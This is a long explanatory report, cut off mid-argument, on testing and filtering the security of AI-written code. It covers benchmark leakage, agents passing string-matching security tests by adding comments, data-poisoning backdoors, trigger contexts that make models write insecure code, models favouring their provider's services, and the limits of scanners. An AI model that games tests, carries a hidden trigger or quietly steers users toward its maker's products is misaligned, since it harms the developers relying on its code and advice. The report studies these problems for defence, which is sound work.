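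The test consists of 80 code-completion tasks, each with a known potential for a vulnerability. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of vulnerability, according to a post about Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode said in its 2025 announcement that its own static analyser judged the answers, so the 56% is a vendor's own measurement, made with a product it sells. The figure is also not comparable with func-sec@1, because Veracode reports the security rate alongside a syntax pass rate, which is a much lower bar than a functional test.

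The average is also a poor guide to whether models are improving, because it includes models from earlier years. If 100 older models averaged 55% and 11 new ones all scored 68%, the average would rise only to 56.3%. The new models' own scores are better evidence. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 has the highest score of the 11 new models, at 68%, but six of them score between 50% and 53%. Many new models are therefore no better on these tasks than the old average.

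Cross-site scripting strongly affects the overall pass rate. In Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), models pass 15% of the tests for this weakness. If the four types of weakness count equally, models must average about 70% on the other three.

This seems to conflict with the steady improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured, but the two studies may both be right about their own tasks. Their study followed model families across 31 types of weakness and tested the code by attacking it, while the other averaged results from many models across four types and scanned the code. Models may also have seen CWEval's tasks before the test.

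### When the test has leaked

CWEval has been public since January 2025, so most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested could have been trained on its tasks and solutions. That could explain some of the improvement. It can't easily explain the flaws that persisted or came back, since a model that had memorised the secure solutions should have avoided them.

Leaks can also lower a model's score, because many benchmarks take their tasks from famous open-source projects and the model may have memorized the code from before the vulnerability was fixed. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original code word for word, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same and occasionally loosened a strict check.

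An agent that can search its surroundings can find the answer without having memorized it. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues cut off network access and removed the project's change history, the fix itself, leftover compiled files and any revealing comments. Endor Labs instead checks its agents' work for cheating. It flagged 16 of GPT-6 Astra's solutions and then cleared them all.

Private cases offer better protection while they stay private. Alibaba's internal vulnerabilities were presumably unfamiliar to most models at first, but SecCodeBench-V2 is now public, and future models may train on it. A developer could keep some tasks unpublished, but outsiders couldn't check the result.

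Wu and colleagues found another way an agent could pass security tests without writing secure code. Some existing tests searched the program's text instead of running it, so an agent could pass them by adding the right comment. They therefore ran each of their own tests on a decoy, the vulnerable program with the lines of the repair pasted in as comments, and kept a task only if the decoy failed.

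### The code and tools around the model

Copilot copied the style of nearby code whether or not that code was secure, and tests on isolated functions miss this effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured it in newer agents by giving them the same task twice and changing only whether similar code nearby was secure.

Researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once occurred, removed the code there, and asked AI coding agents to write the missing code. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. Across five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average difference was 35.4 percentage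 points.

The first experiment had only twenty tasks, and the researchers picked places where there was similar code to copy. In a second experiment, agents wrote complete web applications in a folder that also held unrelated ones, and the average difference was only 7.8 points. Telling agents to follow the existing style made the effect stronger. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code helped some agents but also made them benefit less from secure examples.

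Testing a model alone doesn't measure how a project's existing code affects the model's suggestions, which matters a great deal in use. A company with an old, carelessly written codebase may get much worse code from a model than the model's published results suggest. The company could check this by running a benchmark's tasks inside a copy of its own project.

The software that runs the model also affects the results. In Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, Not Codex*, GPT-5.5 completed 87.2% of tasks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex. Its security scores were closer, at 23.5% and 20.1%. Testing only the model would have missed the 26-point difference in working code.

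It also matters that the test makes the model write code, because a model that can recognise a flaw may still write it. Damie and colleagues instead showed models two versions of a function, from before and after a security repair, and asked which one they preferred. This test takes few resources, and anyone can add new vulnerabilities to it as they come to light. GPT-5.4 chose the secure C or C++ version 87% of the time, even though the prompt did not mention security. But when Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

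### Retesting and publishing the results

A new version of a model can be less secure than an earlier one even if its family is improving. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses examined closely. When models got 50 attempts, the second versions from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all had a wider gap than the first versions. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would not have shown this.

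Santos de Moura and colleagues advise programmers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, rather than assume an upgrade is safer. The same reasoning applies to changing agent software or standing instructions, given how much these affected the other results. The researchers also advise model developers to compare each version with its predecessor on every type of weakness, because a better average can hide a flaw that has returned. With so few tasks per weakness, a worse score is a reason to read the code, as they did, before drawing conclusions.

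They also want developers to publish func-sec@*k* and the gap alongside the usual functional scores. They observe that vendors present new models mainly through functional results. Damie and colleagues likewise propose adding a security score to the benchmark results that companies already release.

The cybersecurity results that developers publish often measure how well a model can analyse and attack software, rather than how often its own code is open to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, OpenAI reports that it solved 88.0% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering test on the first attempt. OpenAI adds that, without its safeguards, the model could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into hardened browsers. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on LSCBench suggest that a model can be much better at either attacking software or writing secure code than at the other.

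Alibaba has published secure-code results for its own model, Qwen3.8-Max. Members of its Qwen team helped create LSCBench, on which the model came third of six with 22.0%. The model also drafted the task descriptions and helped write many of the tests, which might have given it an advantage, though its middling rank doesn't suggest one.

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology extended its general guidance on secure software development to generative AI in publication SP 800-218A. It recommends practices for developers but sets no minimum score on any benchmark of secure code.

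## Testing for flaws that appear only in certain contexts

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's tasks, so a model can score well and still write insecure code for one company, project or kind of program if the benchmark contains nothing like it. An attacker can cause this through data poisoning, and it can also happen by accident.

### Planted flaws

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues showed that poisoning could change a model's suggestions in a few chosen contexts without reducing its overall accuracy. In one experiment, poisoning raised the chance that the model's top suggestion was an insecure encryption setting from 0% to 73% in a single targeted project, but the model almost never put that setting first elsewhere. Even a tester who gave the model the right encryption task would have missed the problem without using files from that project.

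Scores on a test of general ability don't reveal poisoning either. Aghakhani and colleagues ran their poisoned models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. After three rounds of training, the larger poisoned models solved about 34% to 35% of the problems within 50 attempts, while a model trained on clean data solved 32%. Among the smaller models, the clean one did better, solving 18% compared with 15%.

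### Accidental flaws

Ordinary differences in the surrounding code can have a similar effect. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real projects in 145 tasks and had models write it again. The prompts never mentioned security. Within each task, the researchers changed only which other parts of the project the model received.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write the part of an image library that reads a GIF's dimensions. An image with a width of zero can make the program divide by zero, and the library's readers for other formats reject such images. When the prompt included one of those readers, GPT-5.4 copied its check, and the attack failed in all three runs. When the prompt instead included any of four other selections of code, none of which contained the check, GPT-5.4's code passed the functional tests and the attack succeeded every time.

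Insecure examples do harm even when the prompt also contains secure ones. For 74 tasks, Yu and colleagues kept code with the right safeguard in the prompt and added one piece of the project's own code that had the same weakness. The share of answers that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when the added code was irrelevant and of the same length. The effect is much smaller than the 35-point difference that Sun and colleagues measured, perhaps because the model could still copy the secure example.

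Some of these flaws resemble the example of the shop's invoices. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, staff need a particular permission to amend a patient's record, but the code that names this permission is in a different file from the page that makes the change. Models wrote no secure versions in 18 attempts when they received only the page, and 12 in 18 when they also received the relevant code from elsewhere in the project.

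A coding agent could look for that code, but agents mostly search for what they need to make a feature work. Across all the tasks, they found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. The same agent may therefore write secure code when a project keeps its checks close together but insecure code when they are scattered.

### DeepSeek-R1 and political words

The security company CrowdStrike found that words unrelated to the task affected the security of a model's code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike ran the model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

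The test had 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Most versions of this introduction also said whom the code was for, such as a financial institution, or mentioned a place or group, such as Taiwan. There were 121 versions, including the plain one. CrowdStrike sent each model every combination of task and introduction five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model, or 250 per introduction. Another language model then rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

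DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time with the plain introduction and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning.

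In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt to ask DeepSeek-R1 for a website serving a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with user accounts and an administration page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were less serious.

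Taken alone, the Tibet result of 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48, is weaker than it looks. If the words had no effect and the answers were independent, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the plain introduction, chance alone would produce three or four such differences on average. The stronger evidence is that the significant results include several subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is what CrowdStrike had set out to look for.

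The judge's errors may also have affected the result. It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers, so its error rate is about as large as the effect. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller, but errors that depend on the trigger could create a false one, for example if the judge was more likely to label code vulnerable when a comment in it mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike also published no vulnerability rates for the Western models with the same trigger words, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to DeepSeek-R1.

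A small replication attempt in a forum post by gersonkroiz found no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. It used 20 tasks with five answers each, for 100 answers per condition. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, so the failure to replicate is little evidence for or against the effect.

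CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which might then lead it to write worse code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this explanation.

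Later reports describe a similar pattern in other models. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when prompts presented the user as part of the US government. This summary is a database entry and does not represent the OECD's official view. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that code from one of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defence contractor.

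### Why random tests miss rare contexts

Suppose a tester draws *n* requests at random from those that programmers really make, and the model answers all of them securely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by

```text
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n
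```

A tester who sees no flaws in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 1%. With 11,900 flawless answers, the bound falls to about 1 in 4,000. Both bounds apply only to the kind of request the tester sampled, and they limit only the average failure rate across such requests. If a model fails every time in a context that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests, and never elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, well below both bounds.

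The tester may never come across that context at all:

| Different requests tested | Chance that at least one is in the trigger context |
|---|---|
| 119 | 0.1% |
| 11,900 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

In the CWEval study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, each model gave 100 answers to each of 119 tasks, or 11,900 in total. Repeating a task adds no new contexts, so the first row of the table is a better guide than the second to how well the study could find a rare trigger. Even the first row is too favorable, because the tasks were not a random sample of programmers' requests.

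Including the context once may not be enough either. If the model writes insecure code in half of its answers in that context, and the security test has a recall of 60%, the 11% chance falls to about 3.5%. The one failure would also be hard to notice, because today's models write insecure code in many ordinary contexts and it would be one vulnerable program among thousands.

A widely used model, on the other hand, will meet the context often. At ten million requests, it would do so about 100 times.

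*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The researchers estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then measure how this probability climbs among the riskiest requests, for example from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

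The method might help with accidental flaws that gradually become more likely as requests become more unusual, but Jones and colleagues tested it on behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions, not on insecure code. It assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest test requests already show the trend. With a planted trigger there may be no such trend, because the model can behave normally until the trigger appears.

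### Choosing the contexts

A tester who suspects that a particular context triggers security flaws can test it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up. Finding no flaws in 300 answers suggests that the failure rate in that context is at most about 1%, however rare the context is in ordinary use.

The most informative design gives the model the same tasks twice and changes one thing. CrowdStrike changed the introduction, and Yu and colleagues changed the surrounding code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 19% to 27.2%, a tester needs about 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without it. If the tester compares 120 triggers and tightens the significance threshold to account for that many comparisons, the number rises to about 1,000 answers per trigger, or some 120,000 in total. A model developer can afford this, and a large customer might be able to.

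Deciding which triggers to test is harder. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. But a trigger could equally be a programming library, a company's name or a combination of ordinary features, and no list covers every combination.

A customer has an easier task than the model's developer, because it only needs to know how the model behaves in its own projects. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, and warns that general open-source benchmarks are not enough. A hospital's software team that runs security tasks inside its own code will cover most of the contexts that matter to it, including any that an attacker has aimed at the hospital, but it won't learn how the model behaves when writing code for a bank.

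### What theory says about hidden backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even better testing will not always find one. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories (their example is a bank's model for approving loans), and assume that whoever trains the model is dishonest.

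The first result applies to a tester who can only ask the model questions. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that responds only to inputs carrying the equivalent of a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. If signatures are secure, a tester with limited computing power therefore can't expect to find the backdoor by asking more questions.

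The second result covers a tester who can also inspect the whole model and its training data. The proof applies only to certain simple kinds of network, and the trainer has to control the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, some closely related to those behind modern cryptography, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to networks with many layers, with restrictions such as a first layer of fixed random numbers. The honest and altered networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. But the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is a long way from making a model write a vulnerable function. Bogdanov and colleagues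 note that an earlier extension to language models depends on very heavy cryptographic machinery and remains far from practical.

These proofs show that no amount of questioning can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. They establish much less about data poisoning, where the attacker is an outsider who controls only some of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that someone who could inspect the model would probably be able to detect backdoors planted through data.

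Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the same training. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. The proof covers only backdoors that enter training through the labels on the data, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make those examples hard to find by making the trigger rare, so the sampling problem remains.

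Poisoned code models also differ from Goldwasser's classifiers in a way that helps the defender. In her example, a loan applicant who has paid the attacker submits a specially altered application. An attacker who poisons a code model usually has no control over what programmers type, so the trigger has to be something that already occurs in their files. A tester could therefore encounter the trigger, though perhaps only in one company's code.

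### Testing the output instead of the model

All of these limits apply to tests that try to establish in advance how the model will behave. A test of each suggestion doesn't have to predict the context, because if a programmer's file contains the trigger, the check runs on the code the model produced in response. A backdoor can do this kind of harm only by producing insecure code, which is what the check looks for.

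The model that meets its trigger 100 times in ten million requests would probably not meet it in a random test of 11,900 requests before release. If it writes vulnerable code each time it meets the trigger, a check with a recall of 60%, applied to every suggestion, would catch about 60 of the 100 vulnerable suggestions, even if nobody knew the trigger existed.

It is realistic to assume that static analysis will catch 60% of vulnerable programs and let the other 40% through. Yu and colleagues compared static analysis with working attacks on almost 29,000 programs that passed their functional tests. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke, even though the researchers had chosen scanner rules for each task's specific weakness. It also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the attacks. Some of those programs may have been vulnerable, because the attacks missed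 flaws too. When the researchers tried variants of the attacks on a sample of tasks, 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attack failed.

Such recall figures come from accidental flaws. A deliberate attacker may evade the check more often by planting a flaw that common scanners don't report. The planted flaws may also all be of the same kind, so a check that catches 60% of accidental flaws might catch all of the planted ones or none.

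Testing the model is still useful alongside checking its output, which can only reject bad code each time the model writes it. If testing shows that a model writes worse code for certain customers, its developer can look for the cause and correct it.

### Manipulation that is not insecure

Aghakhani and colleagues object that a poisoned model might promote one company's libraries. Their objection applies to every kind of security check, because if the resulting code is secure, scanning it, attacking it and having a security reviewer read it should all reveal no flaws.

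Models do show such preferences, whether or not anyone planted them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Invisible Hand* how one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition service. GPT-3.5, given the same request, just fixed the bug.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, measured how common it is for models to favour their own company's services, using 20 kinds of task for which several companies offer comparable services. A preference for Google's services could reflect their popularity, so the researchers compared each company's models with three models from developers that had no known tie to any of the services. Six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own company's services significantly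 more than the unaffiliated models did. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points, and grew to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent. After it chose a Google service for the first file of a project, about 90% of the provider services it used in later files for unrelated tasks were also Google's.

The objection is right about security tests, but it doesn't show that the manipulation is undetectable. Comparing models can reveal a broad preference, though Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. The comparison would miss a preference that appears only in a rare trigger context, for the same reason that a benchmark misses a rare vulnerability.

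A project can solve much of the problem by checking each suggestion against its own list of approved libraries and services. A simple program can flag anything not on the list without determining whether the model was manipulated, biased or giving good advice. This would have caught the switch from Dragonfly to a paid service, which a vulnerability scanner wouldn't report because the switch isn't a vulnerability. The check doesn't help a new project that hasn't chosen its services, or one that has approved both competing services.

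## Checking each suggestion as it is produced

A programmer who pauses in the middle of a line expects a completion within a fraction of a second, so a check on that completion has to be fast and has to work on unfinished code. A coding agent may work for many minutes before delivering a change to a whole project, which leaves time to scan the code and run it.

### Reading half a function

Suppose a code model offers `read_document` line by line. The secure version begins by building a path:

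```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
```

At this point the code has combined the user's input with the folder but hasn't yet checked the result. If the filter blocks this line, it also blocks secure functions that check the result later. If it allows the line, it has to catch any flaw at `with open(path) as f:`, which is the same in the secure and insecure versions. Whether that later line is dangerous depends on the code between the two lines, so the filter has to read the programmer's file as well as the suggestion.

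The programmer can also change what the filter approved. Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that some editors let a programmer accept a suggestion word by word and then edit it. Someone who accepts only the first line of a secure `read_document` suggestion and types the `open` call by hand ends up with a vulnerable function.

### Copilot's filter

In February 2023, GitHub announced a filter that blocks insecure Copilot suggestions before they reach the programmer. It targets the most common insecure patterns, including hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys written into the code), SQL injection and path traversal. The filter uses language models to approximate the results of a static analyser, so it can check incomplete code in real time. When it blocks a suggestion, Copilot offers an alternative. The announcement gave no figures for recall or precision.

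The filter runs on a server between the model and the editor. According to Salva, this server checks each response for obvious bugs and common vulnerabilities, and truncates or discards any response that fails.

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated part of the study by Pearce and colleagues on a version of Copilot that had the filter. They used 29 of the original Python scenarios, covering 12 types of weakness. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Adding up their results by type gives a more detailed picture:

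| Type of flaw | Vulnerable in the original study | Vulnerable in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Path traversal | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| The nine other types | 151 of 419 (36%) | 86 of 287 (30%) |

The overall rate for the three types GitHub had named fell from 38% to 21%, a larger drop than for the other nine. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from poorly protected passwords, which the repeat study judged without considering how strong the password hashing was. The rate for the remaining eight types rose slightly, from 31% to 34%.

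A working filter would produce this pattern, but GitHub had also upgraded the model, and Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL with different rules for credentials and for one path traversal scenario. The new rules may partly explain the perfect result on credentials. Results got worse in one SQL injection scenario, where 19 of 27 suggestions were vulnerable, compared with 12 of 25 before. Copilot was still putting values from a web form straight into a database command, which is about the simplest form of a flaw that the filter was meant to stop.

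GitHub's current documentation is less specific than the 2023 announcement. In its application card for inline suggestions, GitHub states that content filters detect and block insecure code, but it doesn't name types of flaw there. GitHub also tests for insecure code when it updates the underlying model and compares the results with those of the version in use, but the card's evaluation section includes no results.

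GitHub states on its bug bounty page that Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests". This is compatible with the use of a filter if testing means running the code, since the filter only reads it. Insecure suggestions do not qualify for a reward, though GitHub invites people to report them.

### A model trained on a scanner's verdicts

Microsoft researchers have described a filter of this kind in much more detail. In *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to recognise flaws in code that a programmer is still typing. They prepared the training data in four steps.

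1. They collected the results of CodeQL scans of public projects in seven programming languages. This gave them about 510,000 examples that CodeQL had flagged and five million that it had not.
2. They took a block of code from each example, such as a function or an `if` statement.
3. They cut the block in two at a random character. If CodeQL had reported a flaw, they made the cut somewhere before it.
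4. They labelled the second piece with CodeQL's verdict and kept the first piece as context.

A cut might fall in the middle of a word, so the context ends in `con` and the second piece begins with `nection.query`. A compiler would reject either piece. Training on millions of such cuts taught the model to assess broken code, which is what an editor usually contains. The model has fewer than 100 million parameters, tiny by language-model standards, and returns a result in milliseconds.

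Chan and colleagues first tested the model on 1,006 pieces of code. They took 100 vulnerable pieces from pull requests that had repaired a flaw, and checked by hand that the flaws were real. The other 906 came from files in which CodeQL had found nothing. The model caught 63 of the 100 flaws (63% recall). Its precision was 59%, which implies about 44 false alarms, or roughly 5% of the secure pieces.

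The researchers also tried larger OpenAI models without special training. One of them caught 98 of the 100 flaws, but its precision was 11%, which implies that it also flagged almost 800 of the 906 secure pieces of code. Missing context caused some of the false alarms. In one case, a model reported a memory flaw in four lines of C because the fragment did not show where the program had reserved the memory.

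### How 63% and 90% can both be right

The same paper reports that vulnerabilities fell by up to 90% in a different test, based on the 29 Python scenarios from Pearce and colleagues and 11 new ones in JavaScript. Four code models wrote 25 completions for each scenario. The researchers threw out every completion that their filter flagged and ran CodeQL on the rest. They counted a scenario as vulnerable if at least one remaining completion was vulnerable.

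| Code model | Vulnerable scenarios without the filter | With the filter | Reduction in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 | 2 of 24 | 90% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 19 | 74% |
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 71% |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 | 7 of 20 | 62% |

The 90% is the best of four results, but it is still higher than a recall of 63% would suggest, because the filter clears a scenario only if it catches every vulnerable completion in it. If a scenario had five vulnerable completions and the filter had a 63% chance of catching each, independently of the others, it would catch all five only about 10% of the time. The filter's recall in this test was evidently much higher than 63%.

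One likely reason is how each test identified flaws. In the first test, the flaws were ones that programmers had found and repaired. In the second, they were whatever CodeQL flagged, and the filter had been trained on CodeQL's results. All the JavaScript scenarios and many of the Python ones also came from CodeQL's documentation.

The second test also does not account for false alarms. For code-davinci-002, the filter left no valid completion in six of the 26 usable scenarios, so the calculation includes only the other 20. In the six excluded scenarios, a programmer would have received no suggestion.

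A third figure comes from an extension for the VS Code editor with about 100,000 daily users, where the filter ran after every keystroke on the code people were typing. Over three months it examined about 6.7 million pieces of JavaScript, in which CodeQL found about 1,284 flaws. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the pieces, the filter detected up to 90% of the flaws CodeQL had found.

The filter flagged 1% of the 6.7 million pieces of code, or about 67,000, and CodeQL confirmed fewer than 1,200 of those alerts. The rest may still be real flaws, because CodeQL works badly on fragments. More than half of its reports were of two simple types of flaw, and it reported several others, including SQL injection, less than once in a million pieces. If the filter's precision was still 59%, nearly 40,000 of the alerts were real flaws, about 30 times CodeQL's total. If CodeQL found nearly every flaw,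 fewer than 2% of the alerts were correct. Chan and colleagues had no independent labels for the live code, so they could not measure the filter's precision on it.

### Blind spots that come with the labels

A filter trained this way learns to predict what CodeQL would report. When CodeQL misses a flaw in the training code, the flawed code becomes an example of secure code, which trains the filter to accept similar code. There could be many such examples, since CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs that Firouzi and Ghafari identified by hand, although its recall on the projects that Chan and colleagues used may have been different.

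The filter can still outperform CodeQL in some ways. If CodeQL detects a dangerous database command in a complete file, the filter can learn what the command looks like and recognise it in a fragment that CodeQL can't process. It may also recognise an unusual variation on a familiar mistake. But it is unlikely to learn to detect a type of flaw for which CodeQL has no rule, such as a missing check on who may read an invoice, because none of the training examples are labelled with that flaw.

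Using CodeQL to grade the filter hides these gaps, because a flaw that both miss counts as a success. A fair test needs labels from another source, such as working attacks or the repairs that Chan and colleagues collected for their first test. Even that test was narrow, since 45 of its 100 vulnerable pieces of code had SQL injection flaws and 23 had hard-coded credentials. It also relied on CodeQL alone to identify secure code.

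### Meta's CodeShield

CodeShield, which Meta released with its Llama 3 models, uses hand-written rules instead of a trained model. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector behind it, which has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness. Some rules are plain text patterns, and others use Semgrep or a similar tool for C and C++. The rules are designed to handle code that is incomplete or doesn't parse. The detector looks for risky coding practices, such as using a C function known for memory errors, but doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit them.

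To save time, CodeShield scans code in two layers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first layer takes up to 60 milliseconds and looks for suspicious patterns. If it finds one, a more thorough second layer runs for about another 300 milliseconds. The first layer is enough in 90% of cases, so the average wait is about 90 milliseconds, compared with 360 if both layers ran every time. Meta's current documentation, *CodeShield*, describes the same two layers but gives the first a slightly looser limit of 100 milliseconds.

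CodeShield's second layer receives only code that the first layer flagged as suspicious, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a flaw that the first layer missed. CodeShield's overall recall therefore can't exceed that of the first layer, its quickest check.

Meta reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. These figures come from 50 hand-labelled completions per programming language. The models in that study wrote insecure code in about 30% of cases, so each language probably supplied only 15 to 20 insecure examples, which is too few to estimate recall reliably for any one language.

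The choice of examples probably matters more than their number. Bhatt and colleagues created the test prompts by running the detector on open-source code and asking models to rewrite the passages it had flagged. The completions therefore tended to contain, or narrowly avoid, the kinds of flaw that the detector already had rules for. The 79% recall is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other kinds.

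Outside tests have been less favourable. CodeShield found far fewer types of weakness than CodeQL in the programs that Shahid and colleagues scanned, but they did not label the programs by hand, so the comparison doesn't show what share of the weaknesses each tool found. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that CodeShield flagged 75% of the vulnerable code containing command injection but none of the code containing path traversal, cross-site scripting or poor input validation. That code came from deliberately manipulated models, and other examples of the same flaws might be easier to detect, but missing every example of path traversal in a test still makes CodeShield a weak safeguard against it.

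Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's CodeShield may miss insecure code, and they recommend further static and dynamic testing before suggested code goes into use.

### GitHub's checks on coding agents

Checking a coding agent's finished change avoids many of these difficulties, because the scanner can analyze both `download` and `read_document`, and the project's tests can run.

Since October 2025, GitHub has checked the code that Copilot's agent writes before the agent completes its pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* lists these security tools:

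- CodeQL scans the new code for vulnerabilities.
- Secret scanning searches it for passwords, access keys and similar text.
- A dependency check compares any outside libraries that the agent has added with GitHub's database of known problems.

Copilot code review, the AI reviewer, then checks the code too. If any of these checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing, and summarises its work in the pull request. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, the agent also runs the project's tests and linter, a program that checks for style errors and simple mistakes.

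In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, when they work inside a GitHub project. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* lists the three scanning tools but doesn't mention the AI review. The checks are on by default and need no extra licence, so a team can benefit without knowing about them.

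Each tool detects only certain kinds of problems. According to GitHub, the dependency check looks for malicious libraries and for known vulnerabilities rated high or critical, so it misses known flaws of medium severity and flaws that nobody has reported yet. Secret scanning would find a password in the code but wouldn't detect a web page that shows customers' passwords to strangers. CodeQL's rules still have gaps, though it may do better on a whole project than it has on short programs.

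None of the listed tools attacks the running program, and a project's own tests usually check only that its features work. If an agent wrote the invoice page so that it didn't check which customer was making the request, only the AI reviewer would have much chance of detecting the flaw, unless someone had already written a test for that check.

A person has to make the final decision, because GitHub doesn't allow Copilot's agent to approve or merge its own pull requests. The programmer who requested the work can't approve them either. Administrators can see in the session log which checks ran and what the agent did about the findings. They can also switch off individual checks, and GitHub gives the example of a project on which CodeQL takes a long time. Administrators of large projects may be the most tempted to do this, even though those projects have the most code that could go wrong.

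### "Hundreds" of problems prevented

When GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents, it reported that they had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. This shows that the checks do find things. It doesn't show what share of the problems they find, because that depends on how many there were. Suppose the checks had stopped exactly 500 vulnerabilities:

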